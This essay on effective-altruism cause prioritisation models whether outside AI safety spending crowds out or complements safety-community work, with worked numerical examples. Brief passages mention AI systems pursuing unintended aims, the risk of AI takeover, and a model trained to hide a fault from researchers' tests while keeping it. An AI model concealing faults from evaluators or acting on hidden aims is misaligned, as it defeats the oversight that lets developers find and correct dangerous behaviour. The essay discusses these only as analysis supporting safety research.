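# When outside attention makes AI safety work less valuable: substitutes, complements and shared labels

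## The neglectedness argument and why attention seems to weaken it

Cause prioritisation compares social problems by how much good one more person or one more dollar would do on each. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where time and money help most, use it to choose careers and grants. One of its standard rules is to prefer neglected problems, those that get few workers and little money. For years, preventing a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence looked like a clear priority, since the stakes seemed enormous and the field was small. Companies and governments now also put money into "AI safety", and some people who entered the field because it was neglected conclude that their work there is worth less than it was.

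The work in question is done by the safety community, meaning the people and organisations whose stated aim is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, wherever they work. This includes a researcher at a large AI company if she has that aim, but not a colleague who tunes the company's product so that customers renew their contracts. Much of the community's concern is with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

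### Diminishing returns and the three factors

The marginal value of work is the good that one more unit of effort does, given the effort already going in. Suppose a book manuscript has 100 misprints and each proofreader catches 60% of those that remain. The first finds 60, the second 24 and the third about 10. All three are equally careful and work the same hours, but the third does about a sixth as much good as the first because the others have already caught most of the misprints. The three find about 31 misprints each on average, but a fourth proofreader would find only about four, so the average is a poor guide to the value of adding another.

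Much the same is true of social problems, according to *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. People take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals get harder ones. Mass immunisation of children works extremely well, but governments and several large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor is less likely to find a top opportunity there.

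Holden Karnofsky developed the underlying method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* (the initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness). Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave it a formal version in late 2014. 80,000 Hours adopted that version and calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. Each is a ratio:

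- scale: the good done, divided by the percentage of the problem that gets solved
- solvability: the percentage of the problem that gets solved, divided by the percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources, divided by the number of people or dollars added

When the three factors are multiplied, the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves the good done per extra person or dollar, which is the marginal value. The following example uses invented figures and assumes that doubling the budget would solve about 5% of the problem, whatever the budget is.

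| Factor | $10 million a year already going in | $100 million a year already going in |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: healthy years of life per 1% of the problem solved | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Solvability: share of the problem solved per 1% more resources | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Neglectedness: increase in resources per extra $100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| Product: healthy years of life per extra $100,000 | 70 | 7 |

Ten times the resources means a tenth of the marginal value, provided solvability stays the same as the budget grows. Solvability stays the same when returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of resources brings the same further progress. If progress is k × log R for resources R, then one more dollar adds k/R, where the 1/R is neglectedness in the formal sense.

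In an essay, Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns. He imagines a field of separate problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude, with about as many ten-day problems as hundred-day or thousand-day ones. A problem's difficulty is unrelated to the benefit of solving it, and researchers start with the easy ones. Solving the hundred-day problems takes ten times as much work as solving the ten-day problems but brings the same benefit, so each tenfold increase in total work adds a similar benefit. He also tested the idea on a toy field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. If returns were exactly logarithmic, the marginal return after 1,000 units of work would be a fifth of the marginal return after 200. When he had researchers spread their effort evenly over all the unsolved problems, it was about a quarter.

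He warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or the end of a field. The proofreaders' returns fall faster than the logarithmic approximation implies, because a manuscript has a limited number of misprints. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only where others stay away for bad reasons, such as not caring about the people affected.

### Direct and indirect effort

Estimating R requires a rule about whose work to count. 80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort, by groups consciously working on the problem, from indirect effort, by groups that pursue their own interests or work on something adjacent. In its example, only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent the causes of physical ageing, as opposed to treating cancer or strokes. Biomedical research as a whole receives far more money, and many parts of it answer related questions or develop better methods. 80,000 Hours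 thinks most progress on ageing probably comes from this broader research.

The neglectedness score usually counts only direct effort, because indirect effort is hard to measure and even harder to adjust for how useful it is to the problem. Indirect effort is accounted for under solvability instead. If other groups have already tried many of the promising approaches, doubling the small direct effort will solve less of the problem, so the solvability score should be lower.

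Suppose direct work on a problem comes to $10 million a year, and indirect work achieves as much as another $90 million of direct work would. An extra $100,000 then increases direct effort by 1% but total effort by only 0.1%, so the solvability score should be ten times lower than it would be without the indirect work. Counting the full $100 million under neglectedness and leaving solvability alone gives the same answer. 80,000 Hours also allows that method, as long as the user applies one measure of effort to both factors. But raising the resource count because companies have moved in, and also lowering solvability for that reason, counts the same crowding twice.

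The guide describes this correction only as a reduction, though the example suggests it could also be an increase. If biomedical research produces better methods, a year of anti-ageing research may accomplish more, and doubling the direct effort might then solve a larger share of the problem. The definition of solvability allows for this, but the advice on how to score it does not mention it. This omission matters a good deal for AI.

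### How the argument reached AI

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and the philosopher Toby Ord applied diminishing returns to takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. They call a takeoff fast if it happens over months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. They expected a slow takeoff to draw many more people into safety work because the danger would look imminent. Society might support the work as much as it supports work on climate change, or more, and the total amount of work could rise to perhaps hundreds of times what had been done before. A fast takeoff would leave no time for this. They concluded that safety researchers should generally aim their work at fast takeoffs, where one more year of research adds to a much smaller total.

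Taken at face value, the numbers make this a strong argument. If a slow takeoff brought two hundred times as much work as a fast one and returns were logarithmic, an extra year of research would achieve a two-hundredth as much in the slow case, and preparing for the fast case would be worthwhile even at odds of a hundred to one against it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made a weaker claim, presenting the advice as a hedge and limiting it to direct technical work. On strategy they recommended nearly the reverse, that people with any influence over the speed of takeoff should push for a slow one because it would bring so much more safety work.

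In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) addressed a closely related question by comparing work aimed at AI that arrives within 20 years with work aimed at AI that arrives 20 to 70 years out. The value of the first relative to the second is the product of three ratios: how likely the early arrival is compared with the late one, how well today's work fits the early problem compared with the late one, and how much total work the late problem will receive compared with the early one. The median guesses he collected from colleagues at the institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. Work on early AI therefore came out around three times as valuable, although early AI seemed much less likely.

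That result depends mostly on how much more crowded work on late AI is expected to be. Individual guesses for this last ratio ran from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, with the other medians unchanged, the product falls to about 0.46, which favors work on late AI. The model also assumes that work today has no influence on how much others do later. When Cotton-Barratt tried the opposite assumption, that extra work attracts proportionally more work, he found work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and did not treat either output as conclusive.

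By 2022 a different version was circulating among alignment researchers, who study how to prevent misalignment. It holds that in a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so people who already fear a catastrophe do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, many parts of the problem appear early, in commercial systems too weak to cause a disaster, and industry does a lot of work on them. On this view, the safety community is then a small part of a larger effort, most of which comes later and from people who may be less cautious, so it should work out which parts of the problem those people will neglect and focus on them. Critics dispute the prediction about industry, arguing that companies have a motive to fix only the faults that customers can see.

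One example is using today's AI systems to help people check the answers of the next ones. Safety researchers had proposed methods like this. But a company that already relies on its system to answer questions would probably think of the simple version on its own, and in that case the proposal was closer to a forecast of what industry would do anyway.

This argument is more careful than the one from 2014. Cotton-Barratt and Ord compared whole futures by how many people would be working on the problem in each. The 2022 version assumes a future in which many people are working on it and identifies the areas they would still neglect, so it already implies that outside work lowers the value of some alignment research but not the rest.

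Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also considers expected crowding. This rough research note is about how much difference people can make if AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A common argument is that short timelines offer more leverage partly because the problem is more neglected in them. Forethought agrees that others will spend more if timelines are longer, because governments, philanthropists and other institutions will have more years to notice the risk that AI systems seize control and to build up their budgets. They will probably also understand the problem better, so each dollar they spend will go further. That leaves fewer great opportunities for everyone else.

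Forethought then gives considerations that point the other way. The community's own money, researchers and knowledge can grow over time. A slower takeoff might also bring a period in which funders can hire large numbers of human-level AI workers. And Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30% to 50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, so a one-point cut in risk in the later world may be worth the same as a 1.5-point cut in the earlier one. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once can probably reduce risk by enough more in the earlier world to make up for this, and should concentrate on shorter timelines. Funders probably can't, because they need time to put large sums to use. Forethought says it is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Other people's spending is therefore one consideration among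 several, and longer timelines can be a better focus for donors even when they are a worse one for researchers.

### What the argument assumes about other people's work

These arguments all start from R, the total resources going into AI safety. As more people work on it, R goes up and 1/R goes down. That lowers the value of a particular researcher's next hour only if the newcomers' work is the same as hers, or nearly so. Cotton-Barratt and Ord assumed this when they wrote that a slow takeoff would bring "extra high-quality work which would attack the problem". Cotton-Barratt was more cautious in his 2015 model, which counts "relevance-weighted" resources, so less relevant work adds less to the total. But his colleagues had to estimate the amount of future work and its relevance together, in a single guess.

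It is just as easy to undercount the work being done on a problem. In *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (back-of-the-envelope calculations), Lizka Vaintrob describes people who judge a problem's importance by its broadest definition but its neglectedness by the few people who work under its name. Her example is improving institutional decision-making, a field that looks almost empty if one counts only the people who use that phrase and leaves out all the other work that makes institutions saner. Members of the AI safety community who count only their own community make the same mistake, while those who count everything budgeted as "AI safety" may overcount. Vaintrob adds that a problem can get a lot of discussion without much investment.

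Recent news suggests both that AI safety is attracting more money and that it may still be neglected. The British budget of October 2026 gives an extra £120 million to the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models for risks, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The chip maker NVIDIA has pledged computing capacity worth $250 million over five years, rather than grants, to AI safety researchers in Britain, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). But in a March opinion column for Bloomberg, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people at AI companies who focus on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

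In the formula as it stands, NVIDIA's pledge adds about $50 million a year to R, which makes the field look more crowded. But the pledge makes the next hour of work more valuable for a researcher who has a good experiment and no computers to run it on.

Outside work is work on AI problems that people do for other reasons, such as profit, legal duty or academic interest. It can relate to the community's work in three ways, which the manuscript example can illustrate with three possible hires, each adding one salary to the publisher's accounts. If the publisher hires a second proofreader for the same chapters, the first finds fewer misprints per hour. The second proofreader is a substitute, whose work lowers the marginal value of the first's, typically by producing the same result. If the publisher hires a typist to turn a barely legible handwritten draft into clean pages, the proofreader gets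 through more of it in a day and catches more misprints. The typist is a complement, whose work raises the marginal value of the proofreader's by supplying something she needs. If the publisher hires someone to check the colours on the cover, and lists that salary next to the proofreader's under "quality control", the value of her hour doesn't change, because the two jobs have only a shared label.

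## The test: does outside work raise or lower the value of the next hour?

The publisher can sort its three hires by counting how many misprints the proofreader catches in an hour before and after each hire starts. The equivalent test for AI safety is whether adding outside work, with the community's work held fixed, makes one more hour of community work do more good, less good or the same amount. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the outside work, so the comparison needs a model of how the two kinds of work combine.

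### Two parts of one problem

Suppose safety depends on two parts that work or fail independently. Outside work sets the probability a that one part works, and the community's work sets the probability b that the other does.

Safety sometimes requires both a test that reveals a dangerous system and someone at the company with the power to stop its release. Either does little good without the other. If a is the probability that someone can stop the release and b is the probability that the test reveals the danger, the probability of safety is P = a × b. An hour of work on the test that raises b by one percentage point raises P by 0.3 points when a is 0.3 and by 0.9 points when a is 0.9. If insurers, for their own reasons, insist that someone can stop a release and so raise a from 0.3 to 0.9, they triple the value of that hour.

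In other cases either part is enough. A company might prevent a disaster by training a dangerous aim out of the system or by catching the system when it acts on that aim. Safety fails only if both parts fail, so P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Raising b by one point adds 1 − a points to P, because it helps only where the outside part has failed. That is 0.7 of a point when a is 0.3 and 0.1 when a is 0.9, so the same improvement in the outside part reduces the value of the community's hour to a seventh of what it was.

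Most real cases lie between pure substitutes and pure complements, and we can place them by comparing how much the community's part adds with and without the outside part. Suppose the chance of safety is 10% with neither part, 30% with only the outside part, 40% with only the community's part and 90% with both. The community's part then adds 60 percentage points if the outside part works and 30 if it doesn't, so outside work is a complement. Raising the chance that the outside part works from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the value of community work by 46%. If having both parts gave only a 50% chance of safety, the community's part would add 20 points with the outside part and 30 without it. Outside work would then be a substitute, and the same rise would lower the value of community work by 22%.

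The either-is-enough formula also assumes that the two parts fail independently. Suppose an outside safeguard stops 90% of dangerous failures. The community's next hour adds nothing if it only improves protection against that same 90%, but the safeguard doesn't reduce the value of an hour spent on the remaining 10%. So outside work may substitute for one version of a project but not another, and a researcher who knows which failures the safeguard misses can choose the version that addresses them.

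Economists apply the same test to a firm's inputs. Macmillan's *Alternative Input Combinations*, part of an economics textbook, calls two inputs complements when more of one raises the marginal product of the other. Its examples of substitutes are tractors replacing farm workers and cash machines replacing bank tellers. A tractor can be both, since it replaces several workers and makes its driver far more productive.

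Economists have also described the two extreme cases in work on public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay. They had traditionally added up everyone's contributions to get the total supplied. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the amount for everyone. Hirshleifer's example is Anarchia, a low-lying island where each citizen decides how strong a dike to build and the sea floods the whole island if the weakest dike breaks. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for one cure.

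If the community's dike is three metres high and the outsiders' is two, raising the community's to four adds no protection. Once the outsiders raise theirs to five, every centimetre the community adds counts in full until its dike also reaches five. Under a best-shot rule, where only the highest dike counts, the outsiders' five metres would make the community's three worthless, along with the next centimetre the community added.

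People seem to respond to this difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran experiments in which participants contributed in sequence. The results strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that free riding, or leaving the effort to others, would be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule. But the participants had a stake in the good itself, which an AI company working for its customers may not have.

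### Outside work that does the same job less well

Much safety work is like proofreading, in that many people look for similar faults and total effort matters most. Let x be the community's effort and y the outside effort, both in worker-years. Let r be the relevance weight, which is the value of one unit of outside work as a fraction of the value of one unit of community work on the same problem. Effective effort is then x + r × y. If returns are logarithmic, the good done is ln(x + r × y), where ln is the natural logarithm, and one more unit of x adds about 1 ÷ (x + r × y).

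The table takes a community of 1,000 and adds outside effort of 10,000 where there was none before.

| Relevance weight r | Effort that counts | Fall in the marginal value of community work | Progress the outside work adds, in doublings of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 91% | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 3,000 | 67% | 1.6 |
| 0.01 | 1,100 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1,000 | none | none |

The outside workforce is ten times the size of the community in every row, so you can learn very little from the headcount alone. Anyone who counts all 10,000 as AI safety resources is assuming that r is 1. The marginal value halves when r × y equals x, which happens here at r = 0.1.

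As long as r is zero or more, this formula can only give a loss or no change. Using it therefore assumes that outside work isn't a complement, so a model that can test whether outside work is a complement has to allow for gains as well.

### The general case

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which John Hicks in 1932 and Joan Robinson in 1933 introduced independently, as HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* recounts. It compares the percentage change in the mix of two inputs with the percentage change in the rate at which one can stand in for the other. Call it s. A constant-elasticity function keeps s the same whatever the mix, and combines the two kinds of work into a single quantity of effective effort, E:

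E = (½ × x^p + ½ × y^p)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/s

Here x^p means x to the power p, and the halves give the two kinds of work equal weight. When s is 1, p is zero and the formula is undefined, so its limit, the square root of x × y, replaces it.

For example, suppose outsiders put in ten times as many hours as the community. Making up for the loss of one community hour would then take about three more outside hours at s = 2, ten at s = 1, and a hundred at s = 0.5.

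The model also needs a rate at which returns diminish. Let one more unit of E do 1/E^t of good. When t is 0, each unit does as much good as the one before. When t is 1, returns are logarithmic, and when t is 2, doubling E cuts the value of the next unit to a quarter. The marginal value of community work then follows in three steps:

1. One more hour of community work raises E by ½ × (E/x)^(1/s). This is the derivative of E with respect to x, with 1/s written for 1 − p.
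2. One more unit of E does 1/E^t of good.
3. Multiplying these gives the marginal value of community work, ½ × x^(−1/s) × E^(1/s − t).

Outside effort appears in the result only through E, and E always grows when y does. The sign of 1/s − t therefore determines whether outside work raises or lowers the marginal value of community work. Outside work lowers that value when 1/s is smaller than t, which means s × t is greater than 1. It raises the value when s × t is less than 1 and doesn't change it when s × t equals 1.

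Outside work makes the community's kind of work relatively scarce, so each community hour adds more to E. But it also takes some of the best opportunities, so each unit of E does less good.

This example assumes logarithmic returns, with community effort fixed at 1,000 and outside effort rising from 1,000 to 10,000. At s = 2, E grows from 1,000 to about 4,330. A community hour then adds 2.08 times as much to E as before, but each unit of E does only 0.23 times as much good, so the hour's marginal value falls by 52%. At s = 0.5, E reaches only about 1,820. The hour adds 3.3 times as much to E and each unit does 0.55 times as much good, so the marginal value rises by 82%. At s = 1, the two effects cancel and the marginal value does not change.

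The next table repeats the calculation for slower and faster diminishing returns.

| Change in the marginal value of community work | Slowly diminishing returns (t = 0.5) | Logarithmic returns (t = 1) | Quickly diminishing returns (t = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to replace (s = 2) | unchanged | −52% | −89% |
| In between (s = 1) | +78% | unchanged | −68% |
| Hard to replace (s = 0.5) | +145% | +82% | unchanged |

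Textbooks usually call two inputs substitutes when s is above 1. That cutoff is right for this test only when returns are logarithmic. Outside work can replace the community's fairly easily without lowering the value of the next hour if returns diminish slowly, and even a poor replacement can lower it if they diminish quickly.

We have little reason to be confident about t. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, argues that returns curves come in different scales and shapes, so we can't infer the value of the next dollar directly from the resources already in a field. Similarly, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, say that high neglectedness, in the formal sense, intuitively favors extra work only if returns diminish.

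Someone who thinks s = 2 and s = 0.5 are equally likely should still expect the marginal value to rise by about 15% under logarithmic returns, because the possible gain of 82% is larger than the possible loss of 52%. But at s = 0.5, outside work can at most double the value of the community's next hour, and the rise to 10,000 already produces most of that increase.

It would also be a mistake to estimate s × t by asking how many outside hours one would trade for a community hour. At s = 0.5, the outside work already done has raised the value of the community's next hour by 82%, but one would trade a hundred outside hours for one community hour. That ratio makes the outside work look almost irrelevant, as if it had only a shared label.

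All these numbers are illustrative, including the equal shares and the size of the community, and the model leaves out a good deal:

- It treats outside work as one thing, though a single company may compete with the community on one project and supply what it needs for another.
- It keeps the community's workers where they are, so it exaggerates the loss for a researcher who can move to a task that companies ignore.
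- It ignores the date at which the work gets done.
- It takes outside effort as given, though a company might do less of something because the community already does it, or more because the community has shown it to be worthwhile.
- It applies diminishing returns to the two kinds of work together. If each part of the problem has its own easy and hard tasks, outside work on one part doesn't use up the easy tasks in the other. In the case where safety needs both parts, this is why the value of the next hour triples.

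### Safety and the value of the next hour

A substitute makes the world safer even though it lowers the value of the community's next hour. When either part is enough and b is 0.5, increasing a from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the probability of safety from 65% to 95% and cuts the value of the community's next hour to a seventh of what it was. If the outside group disbanded, the community's hours would regain their old value, but the probability of safety would fall back to 65%.

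A large fall also doesn't settle whether anyone should leave. Suppose an hour of a researcher's time did twenty times as much good on AI safety as on her next best option. After a 91% fall, it would still do about 1.8 times as much. To decide what to do next, she should compare the new value with her alternatives, not with the old value.

The relevance weight can also be negative. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the 80,000 Hours framework, points out that some climate activists campaign for nuclear power or geoengineering and others campaign against them. Even if the two efforts cancelled exactly, the framework would count both and make climate change look less neglected. In the logarithmic model, if r = −0.05 and there are 10,000 outside workers, the effort that counts drops from 1,000 to 500. This erases one doubling's worth of progress and doubles the marginal value of community work.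 Similarly, if a careless typesetter adds misprints, the proofreader's next hour catches more of them, but the book is worse.

Work that hides a problem can make other safety work less valuable while making the world less safe. Suppose a company trains a model to stop showing a fault in researchers' tests without removing the fault, and researchers prevent harm only if the fault shows up in testing and they then diagnose it. If the training cuts the chance that the fault shows up from 0.9 to 0.3, harm becomes more likely and an hour spent on diagnosis is worth a third of what it was. A researcher who looks only at the value of her hour might conclude that the company had solved the problem. An hour spent on finding hidden faults, meanwhile, has probably become more valuable.

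### Objections to neglectedness

Critics of neglectedness have attacked it from several directions, and some of their arguments turn out to be about complements.

Neglectedness can be a poor guide even when complements play no part. Suppose all other funders share a donor's values, know as much and send money wherever the next dollar does the most good. They will shift money until the next dollar does equal good everywhere they give. If returns are logarithmic and progress on problem A matters ten times as much as progress on problem B, they might put $100 million into A and $10 million into B. B looks ten times as neglected, but another dollar does the same good in either. A problem with no funding could even be the worst choice, because well-informed people have considered it and decided not to fund it.

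Defenders of the neglectedness rule reply that it is meant for comparing problems of similar importance and solvability. That helps only if a funder can judge importance and solvability as well as other funders can. If problems A and B look equal to that funder but B gets less money, the others may know something about B that it doesn't. Real funders are only partly informed and only partly share its values, so neglectedness is still some evidence that more money would do more good, but weaker evidence than diminishing returns alone would suggest.

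Neglect is a better sign that more work would be valuable if, as 80,000 Hours requires, others stay away for bad reasons. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) gives a plausible example from Open Philanthropy. Lead exposure does widespread harm, mostly to people in low- and middle-income countries, and gets relatively little public and philanthropic funding. Open Philanthropy uses importance, neglectedness and tractability as proxies for cost-effectiveness when it is hard to estimate directly, which is a more modest use than the one critics often attack.

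This objection applies only partly to outside money. When a company spends on AI problems to keep its customers, its choices are little evidence of where the best chances to prevent a catastrophe are, so its neglect of an area is little reason to doubt that area. But if funders who share the community's aims double their spending on a line of research because they have learned that it is twice as promising, the next dollar there does as much good as before, although the field is twice as crowded.

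Some critics would rather estimate the value of the next dollar directly. In one version of the framework, tractability means the share of the problem that an extra dollar solves, and it depends on existing resources as well as other factors such as political opposition and the need for coordination. An analyst ranks problems by importance and neglectedness, then asks whether the other factors are strong enough to change the ranking. This avoids some double counting, though it can be awkward to judge a problem's tractability while ignoring how much work people have already done on it.

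MacAskill and colleagues define leverage as progress per unit of work now, divided by the average over the whole problem. If a problem needs 1,000 worker-years, the average worker-year solves 0.1% of it. If the next one would solve 0.5%, its leverage is 5, however many people are already working on the problem. Leverage stays at 1 if returns are constant. Otherwise, outside work can raise or lower it.

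#### Work that pays only at the end

Some problems yield almost nothing until every part is done. *Against neglectedness* gives as examples a vaccine, the elimination of an infectious disease, and safe AI if any deviation from perfect design could still be disastrous. It argues that every hour spent on such a problem is worth the same, because somebody has to do the hard parts as well as the easy ones, so diminishing returns hardly matter.

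When the pieces are different jobs, safety needs all of them, so outside work is a complement. A company that finishes its piece makes the missing pieces more valuable.

The objection is weaker when the hours are interchangeable. In a comment on the essay *concave and convex altruism*, Carl Shulman notes that even projects that produce nothing until they are complete have diminishing returns when we don't know how much work they need. Suppose a project needs between 100 and 100,000 worker-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Estimated in advance, the year of work after the first 1,000 has about a 0.0145% chance of finishing the project, and the year after the first 10,000 has a tenth of that chance. Such a project can therefore have exactly logarithmic expected returns, so outsiders who supply the same kind of hours lower the value of the community's next hour.

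Other people's plans also matter more when projects have increasing returns. *concave and convex altruism* gives the example of ten people choosing among ten such projects. Each would be happy with any project as long as the others pick the same one, because scattered contributions achieve little. In a field like that, learning that others have joined a project is a reason to join them.

#### Set-up costs

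Starting work on an untouched problem can be hard. *A cause can be too neglected* takes its examples from animal welfare, such as baitfish and the rodents people feed to pet snakes. Nobody has built up knowledge about these problems, a new organisation would consist of beginners without mentors, and donors would have to start caring about something they had never heard of. With a suicide hotline, experienced people can teach newcomers and donors can fund an existing organisation. The essay calls this a minor argument and notes that learning how promising a new cause is may be worth the difficulty.

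Several readers replied that the formula already handles this, since a small sum would solve very little of the problem and so solvability would be low. That is true, but the answer is different for someone with a large sum. If setup takes three worker-years, a volunteer with one year achieves nothing, while a funder who pays for ten gets seven years of useful work. One suggestion was to calculate neglectedness for an investment of a particular size instead of for one more dollar.

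Economists expect diminishing returns in competitive markets partly because a firm whose unit costs fall as it grows can undercut its rivals and keep growing until those costs stop falling. The pressure to grow is weaker for research fields and charities, since donors may not notice that a field would do better at twice the size. So some fields may stay small enough that adding people would make each person more useful.

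In an essay on when neglectedness misleads, Feng says that returns diminish when an intervention's benefits are modular, additive and independent, as with bed nets. Large up-front investments, learning and spillovers between projects can instead make returns rise before they fall, producing an S-shaped curve. His main example is solar power. Investors worldwide put a record $386 billion into renewables, mostly solar, in the first half of 2025, but solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity. He argues that more investment still speeds up the fall in costs and the building of storage and grid connections.

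The example is better evidence for complementarity than for giving to solar. Cheap panels make work on storage more valuable, but an extra million dollars for panels adds very little to $386 billion.

The set-up cost argument is partly an argument about complementarity. If outsiders have trained researchers, written textbooks and built tools that the community can use, they have done its set-up work, and a single year from a volunteer now makes a difference. If they keep what they have learned inside the company, the community still has to do that work itself. Once a field has passed the steep part of its returns curve, additional people are substitutes again.

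#### The extra worker as a multiplier

A newcomer may also make everyone already in a field more productive. *Against neglectedness* suggests that the more irrationally a field spends its effort, the more there is to gain from someone who can redirect it. Of 76 British animal charities on one list, it counts only four with an apparent focus on factory farming. The essay also calls it odd to avoid an area because money is flooding into it, since an entrepreneur would hardly do so. But an entrepreneur's response depends on what the money funds. A café owner is pleased to see an office block open next door and sorry to see another café.

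*A formalization of negelectness* gives a numerical example. Malaria nets have 100 units of capital and 10 of labour, and work on carbon emissions has 30 of each. Each field's output is 100 times the square root of capital times labour. Malaria nets have almost twice the total resources, yet one more unit of labour there adds about 158 units of output, against 50 for emissions. One more unit of capital adds about 16 units for malaria nets and 50 for emissions. The field to join therefore depends on whether one brings labour or capital, and total resources alone are not enough to choose between them.

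A reply to *Against neglectedness* proposes the same formula for a whole problem, with effective resources equal to the square root of the product of funding and talent. The commenter hopes it will capture cases where extra funding has raised the value of an extra person. Whether it does depends on t. The formula has s = 1, so with logarithmic returns a tenfold rise in funding doesn't change the value of the next person. That value rises only if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically.

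The same holds for anyone who makes a whole field 1% more productive. If returns are constant, the improvement is worth ten times as much in a field ten times the size, and if they are logarithmic, it is worth the same in both. Even with logarithmic returns, that person's next hour keeps its value as the field grows, while the next hour of a colleague whose work outsiders duplicate can lose 91% of its value.

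Claims to be a multiplier of other people's work deserve some suspicion, because every neglected niche is part of some larger, crowded field. Someone who does unusually well in a crowded field may have made other people's work more valuable, or may have found a part of the field where nobody else was working. In the second case, neglectedness was a good guide when judged for that part rather than for the whole field.

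## How much outside work counts, and work that shares only the name

The relevance weight r determines how much outside work of the same kind as the community's lowers the value of the community's next hour of work. People have to estimate r, mostly by multiplying guesses.

### From 90,000 academics to 90

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech, 2020) was an early attempt to estimate how much outside work counts. In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. Estimates like this had helped persuade Leech that the field was the best thing to work on, but he came to think they were too low because they left out academics who work on related problems for other reasons.

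His starting point is the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he puts at 84,000 to 103,000. Four percentages then cut that number down:

- C is the share of academic AI work that goes into capabilities, meaning what AI systems are able to do.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that is also short-term safety work.
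- SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, which for him means controlling an extremely advanced system.

The part of the field that is relevant to long-term safety is then

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

The first term covers capabilities researchers whose work happens to help with safety. His example is robustness, since a system that noise can reliably break is unsafe and not very useful. The second term covers people who already work on short-term safety. Finally, he applies a discount, assuming for the sake of argument that a unit of this academic work is 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed directly at the long-term problem. Academics have paperwork, a publishing schedule and pressure to conform. They also have experienced supervisors, government funding and influence over policy, but he leaves those out to keep the estimate low.

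Leech tells readers to put in their own percentages. The ones below are invented.

| Step | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Academic AI researchers | | 90,000 |
| Capabilities work that is also short-term safety work | 60% × 5% | 2,700 |
| Other short-term safety work | 2% | 1,800 |
| Part of both groups that helps with long-term safety | 10% of 4,500 | 450 |
| After the 80% discount | 20% of 450 | 90 |

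On this estimate, 90,000 academics do as much for long-term safety as 90 members of the community. The same estimate can be expressed as a relevance weight of 0.001 for the average academic AI researcher, 0.02 for the 4,500 whose work touches short-term safety, or 0.2 for the 450 whose work carries over to long-term safety. A weight is therefore meaningful only if one knows which outsiders it applies to, and it is easy to mistakenly apply the 0.2 from one source to the 90,000 from another.

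SL appears in both terms, so the formula can be written SL × (C × CS + S), and the result is proportional to SL. The 90,000 academics are worth 450 community members if SL is 50%, 9 if it is 1%, and none if it is zero. Leech says that if short-term and long-term safety are really two separate problems, the relevance of mainstream work would be near zero. He only has to assume that some work on current systems will carry over, but the size of his result depends on how much does.

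The effect also depends on the size of the community, which was not much clearer. By his account, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, since late 2018, and 37 of them worked on safety full-time. About 110 researchers appeared in a review of the field's 2019 publications. A mailing group had 400 members, nearly all junior. Outside work equivalent to 90 people's work lowers the marginal value of community work by 71% if the community has 37 members, by 45% if it has 110 and by 18% if it has 400.

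### Estimating the weight from the total

In a reply to Leech, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris estimated the community's share directly, guessing that it did something like 70% of the work on AI safety, weighted by value. With pure substitution and logarithmic returns, that share is also the fraction of the community's marginal value that remains, because both equal x ÷ (x + r × y). His guess therefore implies that outside work lowers the value of the community's next hour by 30%. For a community of 110, the outsiders' work would equal that of about 47 community members. In the worked case, where 450 academics do relevant work, this requires a discount of about 90% instead of 80%.

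Shlegeris gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the two contributions. He doubted it mainly because he thought alignment probably needs focused attention, so people trying to do something else won't help much with the core problems. He also objected that Leech's evidence fit badly with the idea that the two groups contribute about equally. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from about two decades, such as adversarial training, in which developers train a system on inputs made to fool it. He had then named two pieces of community work from a single year that he considered more significant. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones he had happened across.

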